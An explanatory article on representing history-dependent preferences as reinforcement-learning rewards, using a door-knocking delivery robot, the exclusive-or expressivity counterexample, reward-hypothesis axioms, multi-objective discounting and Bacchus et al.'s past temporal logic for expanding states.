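# Representing history-dependent preferences in reinforcement learning rewards

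## Why a preference about the past needs memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The designer conveys preferences to the agent only through these rewards. Some preferences concern a single moment, such as not hitting a wall, while others concern a sequence of events. For example, a household may want a robot to bring parcels to its door, but not to knock again a minute after the last knock. Whether the next delivery is welcome then depends on when the robot last knocked, and a reward computed from the present moment alone cannot take that into account.

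In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the field's usual assumption that only the current state matters is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that tasks with history-dependent rewards may be more the norm than the exception in practice, since people tend to describe a task as a series of milestones, each with its own reward. This argument rests on how people describe tasks, and nobody seems to have measured how common such tasks are.

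### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a next state. By definition, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, which is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery has a fixed probability of draining it completely, regardless of what the robot did earlier.

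A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever then has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A designer who cares about the long-run rate of reward can use the average reward per step instead.

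Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, write a history as an alternating list of all states and actions so far, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), ending with the current state. A history-dependent policy can use the entire list, while a memoryless policy uses only the current state, which makes it far easier to store and run. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, recall that every finite MDP has a deterministic memoryless policy that maximises the expected reward, so an agent loses no expected reward by ignoring earlier states and actions. This holds only if the reward depends on the current step alone and the agent sees the full state.

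### What "Markov" and "stateless" refer to

A Markov reward assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, while a non-Markovian reward assigns one to each history, so the same step can earn different amounts depending on what came before. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) defines the two this way and keeps the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the more general model of *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's next observation may also depend on the whole history. The parcel problem does not need that much generality, because only the reward for knocking on the door depends on history.

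Programmers often call a Markov reward stateless, meaning that the reward function keeps nothing between calls, so the same arguments always produce the same number. Those arguments can still include information about the past. A function that receives only "at the door, delivering" must give every delivery the same reward. If its argument also includes "last delivery one step ago", the function can penalize the robot for delivering again too soon and still be stateless. Whether a given reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is defined.

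*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. A course lecture from McGill University (2026) accordingly counts whatever the agent should have remembered as part of the state. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) work with rewards that can be non-Markovian relative to the environment's states but become Markovian, with no change to the reward itself, when those states are paired with a small memory.

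Sometimes the physical state already reflects the relevant past. The can-collecting robot's battery level roughly indicates how much it has searched since it last charged. If a delivery robot had to drive back to a depot for each parcel, its empty hold would already rule out a second knock. The problem arises when the designer cares about past events that have left no trace in the state.

### One door, two actions

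A robot stands at one door with a full load of parcels. At each step it may deliver (D) or wait (W). A delivery earns +1, or −1 if either of the two previous steps was a delivery, because deliveries that close together annoy the household. Waiting earns 0. The best behaviour is to repeat D, W, W, since waiting any longer between deliveries leaves parcels in the hold unnecessarily.

Suppose the designer tries to produce this pattern with a memoryless reward, and the state says only "at the door". The state never changes, so the reward function has just two numbers to offer, x for D and y for W. Under the pattern, deliveries fall on steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. At a discount of 0.9 they contribute

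x(1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + …) = x/(1 − 0.729) = 3.69x.

The waits fill the remaining steps and contribute 6.31y, so the pattern's return is 3.69x + 6.31y. The two weights sum to 10, which makes this return ten times a weighted average of x and y. A robot that always delivers gets 10x, and one that always waits gets 10y. Since a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, one of these constant policies always does at least as well as the pattern. Always delivering is optimal when x is larger, and always waiting is optimal when y is larger. The pattern is optimal only when x and y are equal, and then every other behaviour is optimal too, including the one the household complained about.

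Adjusting the numbers does not help. A designer who sees the robot knocking too often may cut the reward for deliveries or add a small one for patience, but the best policy stays the same until y exceeds x, and then deliveries stop altogether. A different discount factor changes the weights on the rewards but not which action is best. Giving the robot a perfect memory does not help either, because a robot that recalls every past delivery still collects the most reward by repeating the action with the higher reward. The door is about the smallest example of this problem, and general impossibility results cover much larger environments.

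### Adding a counter

Adding one variable, a counter c, fixes this. A delivery sets c to 2, and each wait lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0, so c is the number of further steps for which a delivery would be unwelcome. The reward function now takes c as an argument and gives +1 for a delivery at c = 0, −1 for a delivery at c = 1 or 2, and 0 for waiting. The function is still stateless because c holds the memory. With c as the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP, small enough to write out in full. The last column gives the return when the robot takes the action shown and then acts optimally.

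| Counter c | Action | Reward | Next c | Return (discount 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | +1 | 2 | 3.69 |
| 0 | W | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 1 | D | −1 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 1 | W | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 2 | D | −1 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 2 | W | 0 | 1 | 2.99 |

Starting from c = 0, the pattern D, W, W earns 1 every third step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.729) = 3.69. Just after a delivery, the robot is two waits away from c = 0, so its return is 0.9² × 3.69 = 2.99. If it knocks again at once, it loses 1 and resets the counter to 2, which lowers its return to −1 + 0.9 × 2.99 = 1.69. At every value of c, the action in the pattern is better than the alternative, which is enough to make the pattern optimal in a discounted MDP. Its average reward is 1/3 per step.

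The counter c can replace the full history because it meets two conditions that Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, say a summary of the past should meet. Its next value depends only on its present value and the action, and it predicts the reward for an action as well as the full history would. A simpler memory, a single flag for "delivered on the last step", meets only the first condition. When the flag is off, a delivery may earn +1 or −1 depending on what the robot did two steps ago, which the flag no longer records. A memory is sufficient if it keeps every distinction needed to determine present and future rewards. The complete history is always sufficient, but it grows without limit, while c never takes more than three values.

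### Hiding the counter from the robot

So far, both the reward function and the robot have had access to c. If the robot can no longer see c but the reward function still uses it, the reward still fully represents the household's preferences, and the robot would still earn 3.69 for D, W, W. The problem is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a complete state exists but the agent receives only an observation, which may contain less information.

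The robot's observation is the same at every step. A memoryless policy therefore comes down to a single number p, the probability of delivering. At p = 0 the robot earns nothing. At p = 1 it earns +1 once and −1 ever after, for a return of −8. In between, a delivery is welcome only if the robot happened to wait on both of the previous two steps, which has probability (1 − p)². A delivery then earns (1 − p)² − [1 − (1 − p)²] = 2(1 − p)² − 1 on average, and the average reward per step is

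p(2(1 − p)² − 1).

This reaches its maximum of about 0.067 at p ≈ 0.14. The robot then knocks on roughly one step in seven, still annoys the household with about a quarter of its deliveries, and collects a fifth of the 0.333 it would collect if it could see the counter. Above p ≈ 0.29 it does worse than a robot that never moves. The gap is similar for discounted return, where the best fixed probability yields about 0.79 from a fresh start, compared with 3.69 when the robot can see the counter.

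Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe the same problem for a robot that should bring coffee only on request. A learner that does not account for its reward's dependence on the past may settle on never making coffee or always making it. The door robot's best p does better than both extremes because chance spaces the deliveries out a little. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that randomising can simulate memory to some extent.

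A two-state example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, shows how much reward an agent can lose without memory. The two states look identical to the agent. Action A is right in one and action B is right in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could tell the states apart would receive R at every step. The best deterministic memoryless policy receives R once and then −R at every later step. Choosing between A and B at random with equal probability averages 0 per step. Strict alternation would make at most one mistake and then receive R at every step, but the agent would have to remember at least whether the current step is odd or even. R can be arbitrarily large, so the differences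 between these policies can be too. Singh and colleagues used the example to reject the hope that standard learning methods would perform only slightly worse when a little of the state is hidden.

Montúfar and colleagues state that, in general, the best memoryless policies under partial observation are random. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on how widely random policies beat deterministic ones, and suggests that the answer depends heavily on what the agent observes. In the door example, the observation carries no information, so we can calculate directly which kind of policy is better. More importantly, the random policy earns four-fifths less reward than the agent that can see c.

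A clock is a better substitute. A robot that counts steps in threes can deliver on every third one and recover the full 3.69 without seeing the counter. Sinha and colleagues study such periodic policies in a harder example, in which the agent moves along a line of numbered cells and sees only whether its cell is odd or even. An agent that tracked its position exactly would get a return of 10. The best fixed rule without randomness gets 4.02, a repeating schedule of length 3 gets 7.48, and one of length 9 gets 9.61. A longer schedule is not always better, since one of length 4 gets only 6.18. Similarly, at the door, a schedule of length 2 can do no better than waiting forever. A clock is still a form of memory, and it works here only because the robot's own schedule determines everything that happens. If a second robot began serving the same door, the clock would stop matching the counter,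 and the robot would need an actual record of deliveries.

Modern agents usually try to learn such a record with a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a summary from one step to the next. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five such networks against a memoryless one. In one of their tasks, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so the agent has to remember where it went wrong. The memoryless agent succeeded in about 6% of trials and the others in 14% to 20%. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, the two strongest networks reached 56% and 63%, two older designs stayed below 20%, and the memoryless agent fell to almost zero. The hidden information in this task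 is a feature of the world, whereas in the door example it is a term in the reward, but in both cases the right action depends on something earlier that the current observation leaves out. The results also suggest that such a task requires memory but that memory alone is not enough, because a network that can carry a summary still has to learn what to put in it.

### Where the memory can go

Both the reward and the agent need the memory if the robot is to carry out D, W, W and be rewarded for it, unless something else enforces the spacing. Designers supply this memory in three main ways.

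- Through the observation, the designer shows the robot its own last two actions along with the view of the door, and has the reward function check the same two actions.
- With state augmentation, the designer adds c to the state, where both the reward function and the policy can use it.
- With an action mask, a rule outside the robot keeps track of c and removes D from the available actions while c is above 0.

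The mask changes the problem more than the others do. Once early deliveries are impossible, a memoryless reward of +1 per delivery is enough, because D, W, W is the fastest sequence that the mask allows. The robot does not need to know c, since it can deliver whenever the mask permits. The textbook's can-collecting robot is a simpler example, because recharging is not among its options when the battery is high. However, a mask cannot make exceptions. Under the reward with a counter, an urgent parcel worth +5 could outweigh the −1 for knocking too soon, and the robot would learn to deliver it early, whereas the mask would force it to wait.

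Showing the robot its past actions is equivalent to giving it a counter when the rule reaches back two steps. For longer rules, the list of past actions grows, while the counter is still one number. If each step lasted a second and the household wanted an hour between deliveries, the robot would have to see 3,599 past actions.

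## Grid worlds that defeat every memoryless reward

In the door example, no memoryless reward worked because the household wanted a pattern that the robot could not follow without some kind of memory. Memoryless rewards can also fail when every behaviour the designer would accept is a memoryless policy. Suppose a robot moves around a grid, its state is its position (x, y), and the designer wants it to pick one direction (left, right, up or down) and stick to it. Each of the four acceptable policies takes the same action in every cell, so the robot needs no memory to follow it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) points out that no memoryless reward can rank these four policies above all the others.

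### When a reward expresses a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice chooses only the reward function. The environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed. She can describe her task in one of three ways.

- With a set of acceptable policies, she lists the deterministic memoryless policies she would accept and rejects all others.
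- With an ordering of policies, she ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked.
- With an ordering of trajectories, she ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she may prefer sequences that reach a goal safely within thirty steps.

A reward function expresses the task if the returns from the start state agree with Alice's description. When she describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' strict condition requires all of them to tie for the highest return. Their looser condition allows the returns to differ as long as every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

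Their main theorem is that for each type of description, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. The door example can be written as a trajectory ordering that ranks D, W, W, D above both D, D, D, D and W, W, W, W. No pair of rewards for D and W produces that ordering, for the same reason as before.

### Two failures in a world with two states

The two main counterexamples each have a left state, where the agent starts, and a right state. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2. We write a policy as a pair, so (2, 1) means action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right.

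In one counterexample, action 2 keeps the agent in the left state, and Alice accepts only the policy (2, 1). Agents following (2, 1) and (2, 2) both repeat action 2 in the left state forever and never reach the right state. Every reward function therefore gives them the same return, so Alice cannot give (2, 1) a higher return than (2, 2).

In the other, both actions move the agent to the opposite state, and Alice wants the agent to use a different action in each. She accepts (1, 2) and (2, 1) and rejects (1, 1) and (2, 2). This is the "exclusive or" of logic, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, R₁ and R₂ the rewards on the right, and γ the discount factor. The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the right at the steps between, so the return of (1, 2) is

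(L₁ + γR₂)/(1 − γ²).

The other three returns have the same form. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to

(L₁ + L₂ + γR₁ + γR₂)/(1 − γ²),

and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal with return M, the unacceptable ones must also total 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M and are optimal too. The looser condition fails as well, since two larger numbers cannot have the same sum as two smaller ones.

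Abel and colleagues state that no memoryless reward can express this task, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. A step in one of their other proofs explains why. Starting from any policy, an agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If a reward expresses Alice's set, every policy along a route that starts from an acceptable policy must also be acceptable. Her acceptable policies must therefore form a connected network, in which each link changes the action in a single state. The policies (1, 2) and (2, 1) differ in both states, and the only policies between them are the two that Alice rejects. Similarly, any route from "always left" to "always up" for the robot on the grid passes through policies that mix directions.

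A connected set can still fail the strict condition. Suppose Alice rejects only (2, 2), and rewards action 1 with 1 and action 2 with 0 in both states. At a discount of 0.9, the returns are 10 for (1, 1), 5.26 for (1, 2), 4.74 for (2, 1) and 0 for (2, 2). These returns meet the looser condition. The strict condition is impossible to meet, because if (1, 2) and (2, 1) tied for first place, (2, 2) would again tie with them.

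### What memory can repair

Alice can solve the exclusive-or task by adding memory to the state, in the form of a variable that records the agent's first action. The first action earns 0. After that, the agent earns 1 for repeating its first action in the left state and 1 for using the other action in the right state. At a discount of 0.9, both acceptable policies have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The unacceptable policies earn 1 only when they come back to the left state, for a return of 4.26. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, mention a follow-up by Abel and others that also resolves this counterexample by constructing a new state.

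Unlike the door robot, the agent here can behave well without memory, because the acceptable policies are memoryless. Only the reward function needs the new variable. Learning would be harder if the agent couldn't see that variable, though, since the same action in the same state would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 while the agent was still experimenting.

Memory doesn't help with the state that the agent never reaches, because the two policies produce identical histories. Alice could start the agent on the right some of the time and give a reward of 1 for action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. This would make (2, 1) the only optimal policy, but it would also change the environment. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assuming that a preference depends only on the histories the policies produce. This seems reasonable. If Alice cares about the right-hand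 state because somebody might carry the agent there, her model of the environment should include that possibility.

### Checking whether a suitable reward exists

Alice can check for these failures with an algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which either finds a Markov reward for her task or shows that none exists. The algorithm uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state, like the 3.69 and 6.31 in the door example. Alice's requirements therefore become linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints.

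Under the strict condition, the algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns. Their return must also exceed, by some margin ε, that of every policy on the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The algorithm maximizes ε. If ε is positive, it outputs the reward function, and otherwise no Markov reward exists. Checking the fringe is enough because changing an unacceptable policy into an optimal one, one state at a time, always involves a fringe policy. In the exclusive-or world, the fringe consists of (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the equal sums rule out a positive ε.

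The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be very large. In a world with ten states and four actions, an ordering of every policy would cover 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million. If Alice must choose rewards from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

A suitable reward may also depend on the environment. Suppose action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, and Alice wants action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. The agent then ends up staying on the left, so she can reward it for being there. If the actions swap effects, the same policy keeps the agent on the right. No reward that depends only on the state works in both worlds. Alice could avoid this conflict by rewarding actions, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist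 for those rewards too.

To estimate how often rewards fail, the researchers tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. Their default environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount of 0.95. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The success rate was higher under the looser condition, and it fell as the sets grew larger or their policies became less alike. Much of the failure occurs because a set must be connected to have a suitable reward. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in exactly one state, so at most a tenth of randomly chosen pairs can have a suitable reward. Designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, so these experiments do not measure how often people want something that a Markov reward fails to express.

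A second experiment used a 4 × 3 grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, with a goal cell, a fire cell and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both steer in a safe direction and rely on slipping to make progress. An agent learned by Q-learning, which uses experience to estimate the return of each action in each state. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This confirms that the designed reward can teach an agent acceptable behaviour, but the researchers had to know the acceptable policies to compute it.

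### The conditions for a Markov reward

Alice's task descriptions do not show what her inexpressible preferences have in common. To find a general condition, Bowling and colleagues examined the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They start from preferences over histories and lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice.

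- Completeness: of any two options, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, such that the better lottery is always the one with higher expected utility. A reward then follows immediately. After history h, the reward for a new step t is the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). This reward may depend on the whole history, though, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that

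u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two futures can weaken the preference between them, or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward with such a discount represents them.

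The exclusive-or task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be action 2 on the right and B be action 1 on the right. After action 1 on the left, Alice prefers A, so u(A) must exceed u(B). After action 2 on the left, she prefers B, so u(B) must exceed u(A). The door example violates the axiom in the same way, since an earlier delivery can make the next one unwelcome.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus a penalty times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the penalty exceeds 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Adding that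 reward to the state solves the problem.

Giving a reward function memory does not help it represent a preference that violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer for whom any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. No single numerical utility represents this preference, even one computed from the complete history. The paper shows that a list of numbers can represent it if the agent compares the most important number first and uses the next only to break ties.

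### Work, play and two discount factors

Even if each of two objectives has a Markov reward, their combination may not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding its two discounted totals.

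| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

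Pitis shows that this problem is general. He proves that when there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no method of combining preferences can meet all of the following conditions. The individual and combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow matches tomorrow's ranking of them. If every objective is indifferent between two options, the combined preference must be too. The method must also work for any set of individual preferences, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

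The proof calculates the same value in two ways. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. Suppose two plans for tomorrow have equal value for the work objective but differ by Δ for the play objective, which has weight w. If we apply play's own discount factor, today's combined values for the two plans differ by w × 0.5 × Δ. If we apply the combined discount factor γ, they differ by w × γ × Δ, so γ must be 0.5. The same argument with two plans that differ only for work shows that γ must also be 0.9, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the objectives share a discount factor.

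Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount and divides it by the combined discount. In the example, both weights start at 1 and the combined discount for the first step is 1, so after a day of play the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Adding each objective's weight to the state makes the combined reward Markov again. Adding the full history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

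In this example, both discounts are constant, so the weights depend only on how many days have passed, and a clock would be enough to track them. In the general theorem, discounts can vary with the state and action, and when they do, the weights depend on what the agent did.

Pitis leaves open how to choose the combined discount and treats the choice as a question of values. The updated weights also bind the agent permanently to its first day's preferences. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. With one such setting, an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play will play once, work for 14 steps, and then play every tenth step. By the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

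### Does enlarging the state solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that a designer can always put the relevant past into the state. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* proves a version of this for rewards that a finite automaton can compute, by adding the automaton's state to the environment's state.

The reply is largely right about what is possible. If the state contains the full history, the change-in-utility reward is Markov for any preference that satisfies the first four axioms. But then the agent never meets the same state twice in a single run, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Abel and colleagues restrict their study to Markov rewards partly for this reason. They also assume that Alice receives an environment whose states are already chosen, and note that a history-based reward raises the question of whether those states must change too.

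Enlarging the state therefore shifts the difficulty from choosing rewards to choosing what the state should record. In the exclusive-or world this is easy, since recording the first action only increases the number of states from two to five. In larger problems, the designer has to work out which past events matter before writing a reward that uses them. Pitis's result shows that a state sufficient for each objective separately may be insufficient for their combination, so a designer who adds an objective may have to revise the state as well.

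More recent work treats Markov reward as one of several ways to represent a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. Abel and Ho informally summarize the 2021 theorem as showing that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. This claim is stronger than the original theorem, and it is false in a world with one state, where Alice can give the highest reward to whichever actions she accepts.

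Abel and Ho argue that designers care about how easily an agent can compute with a representation, as well as what it can express. Markov rewards have lasted partly because they suit dynamic programming, which builds up the value of a long plan one step at a time. According to Abel and Ho, two alternatives also support dynamic programming and can express more than a Markov reward over the original states. These are temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, and the reward machines that often represent such rules.

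## The coffee robot: turning a rule about the past into extra state

Bacchus and colleagues automated the choice of what to add to the state when the designer can write the reward rule as a logical formula. In their example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. The original state records whether the robot has just delivered coffee and whether somebody has just requested it, but not whether somebody requested it earlier.

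A programmer could fix this by adding a flag that records whether a request is outstanding. Bacchus and colleagues point out that choosing what to add generally takes considerable cleverness, especially if the designer wants to add as few states as possible. Their algorithm takes an MDP and a set of reward formulas and produces a larger MDP that standard methods can solve.

### A logic that looks backwards

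The formulas start from basic statements about the current state, such as C for "somebody has just requested coffee" and G for "the robot has just delivered coffee". The usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine them. Four more operators refer to the past.

- ⊖φ, "previously φ", means that φ was true one step ago.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ", means that ψ was true at some step, possibly the current one, and φ has been true at every step after it.
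- ◇φ, "once φ", means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- □φ, "always φ", means that φ is true now and was true at every earlier step.

All four refer to the past because a reward should depend on what has happened, not on what will happen. Repeating ⊖ reaches further back, so ⊖²φ means φ was true two steps ago. ◇ₖφ is short for ⊖φ ∨ ⊖²φ ∨ … ∨ ⊖ᵏφ and means φ was true at least once in the previous k steps. Unlike ◇φ, it leaves out the current step.

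The designer assigns a number to each formula, and at every step the agent's reward is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true. Common rules take the following forms.

| What earns the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every delivery | G |
| Only the first delivery ever | G ∧ ¬⊖◇G |
| A delivery with no other in the previous k steps | G ∧ ¬◇ₖG |
| Any delivery after a request | G ∧ ◇C |
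| Only the first delivery after a request | G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) |
| Any delivery within k steps of a request | G ∧ ◇ₖC |
| Only the first delivery after a request, within k steps | G ∧ ◇ₖC ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) |

With G ∧ ◇C, a single request would earn the robot a reward for every later delivery. The formula with S prevents this because it requires that, at the previous step, there had been a request with no delivery since. Formulas with deadlines can also reward repeat deliveries. If somebody asks for coffee at step 0 and the robot delivers at steps 2 and 3, G ∧ ◇₃C rewards both deliveries, and adding ⊖(¬G S C) limits the reward to the first. A designer can also reward speed by attaching r₁ to G ∧ ⊖C, r₂ to G ∧ ◇₂C and r₃ to G ∧ ◇₃C. A delivery one step after the request then earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃, while a delivery three steps after it earns only r₃.

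Bacchus and colleagues describe G ∧ ¬◇ₖG as rewarding G at most once every k steps, which matches the preference of the household that dislikes frequent knocking. If G now means "the robot has just delivered a parcel", the designer can reproduce the rewards of the door example exactly by attaching +1 to G ∧ ¬◇₂G and −1 to G ∧ ◇₂G. As before, even an unwelcome delivery restarts the waiting period.

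Small changes to a formula can change the rule. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, write the same rule as G ∧ ⊖¬G ∧ … ∧ ⊖ᵏ¬G, meaning that each of the previous k steps had no delivery. Nothing precedes the first step, so any formula that begins with ⊖ is false there. Their version therefore gives no reward during the first k steps, even for a first delivery, which the rule should reward.

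### Working backwards through a state

The algorithm uses regression to decide what the robot should remember. The regression of φ through a state s is the formula that must have held at the previous step for φ to hold now, given that the current state is s. A few rules are enough to calculate it.

- A basic statement becomes "true" if it holds in s and "false" if it does not.
- For ¬ and ∧, the algorithm regresses the parts and combines the results with the same symbol.
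- ⊖φ becomes φ.
- φ S ψ becomes Regr(ψ, s) ∨ (Regr(φ, s) ∧ (φ S ψ)), where Regr stands for regression.

The last rule works because "φ since ψ" holds exactly when either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held at the previous step. The rules for ◇ and □ follow the same reasoning.

The formula G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) rewards the first delivery after a request. Its regression through a state with no delivery is "false", since no past could make the formula true there. Its regression through a state with a delivery is ¬G S C, so the reward depends on whether ¬G S C held one step earlier. Regressing ¬G S C gives three cases.

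- If somebody has just requested coffee, the result is "true".
- If the robot has just delivered coffee and there is no new request, the result is "false".
- If neither has happened, the result is ¬G S C again.

The robot therefore needs one bit of memory. A request turns the bit on, a delivery without a new request turns it off, and otherwise it keeps its value. A programmer would have added this flag for an outstanding request by hand, but here both the flag and its update rule follow from the formula.

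### From four states to twelve

Each state of the expanded MDP pairs an original state, which Bacchus and colleagues call the base state, with a label. The label is a formula about the past that must be true of every path leading to that expanded state. It must determine whether each reward formula is true and contain enough information to determine the next label. If the label at a state depends on whether φ is true, then the labels at all the states that can lead there must determine whether the regression of φ is true.

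The algorithm first collects, for each base state, the formulas that its labels may need. It then explores forwards from every possible starting state. For each transition, it uses regression to find the one label that fits the next state, adds that pair of state and label if it is new, and copies the transition's original probability. Finally, it gives each expanded state the rewards that its label implies.

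Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with the reward formula Q ∧ ⊖⊖P, meaning that Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The only two basic statements, P and Q, give four base states, and in the example each can be reached from every other.

| Base state | What the label records | Expanded states |
|---|---|---|
| P true, Q true | P one step ago, P two steps ago | 4 |
| P false, Q true | P one step ago, P two steps ago | 4 |
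| P true, Q false | P one step ago | 2 |
| P false, Q false | P one step ago | 2 |

When Q is true, the label has to record whether P was true two steps ago, which decides the current reward, and whether P was true one step ago, which may decide the next reward. When Q is false, there is no reward now, so P's value two steps ago doesn't matter. The total is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12.

Suppose P is true and Q is false at step 0, both are false at step 1, and Q is true at step 2. The label at step 1 includes ⊖P, which means that P was true one step ago. At step 2, the algorithm regresses ⊖⊖P to ⊖P, finds ⊖P in the label from step 1, and assigns a label that implies the reward.

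Four of the twelve states exist only because Bacchus and colleagues let the reward depend solely on the state the agent enters. If the reward can also depend on the state the agent leaves, recording P's value from one step ago is sufficient in every state, and only eight states are needed.

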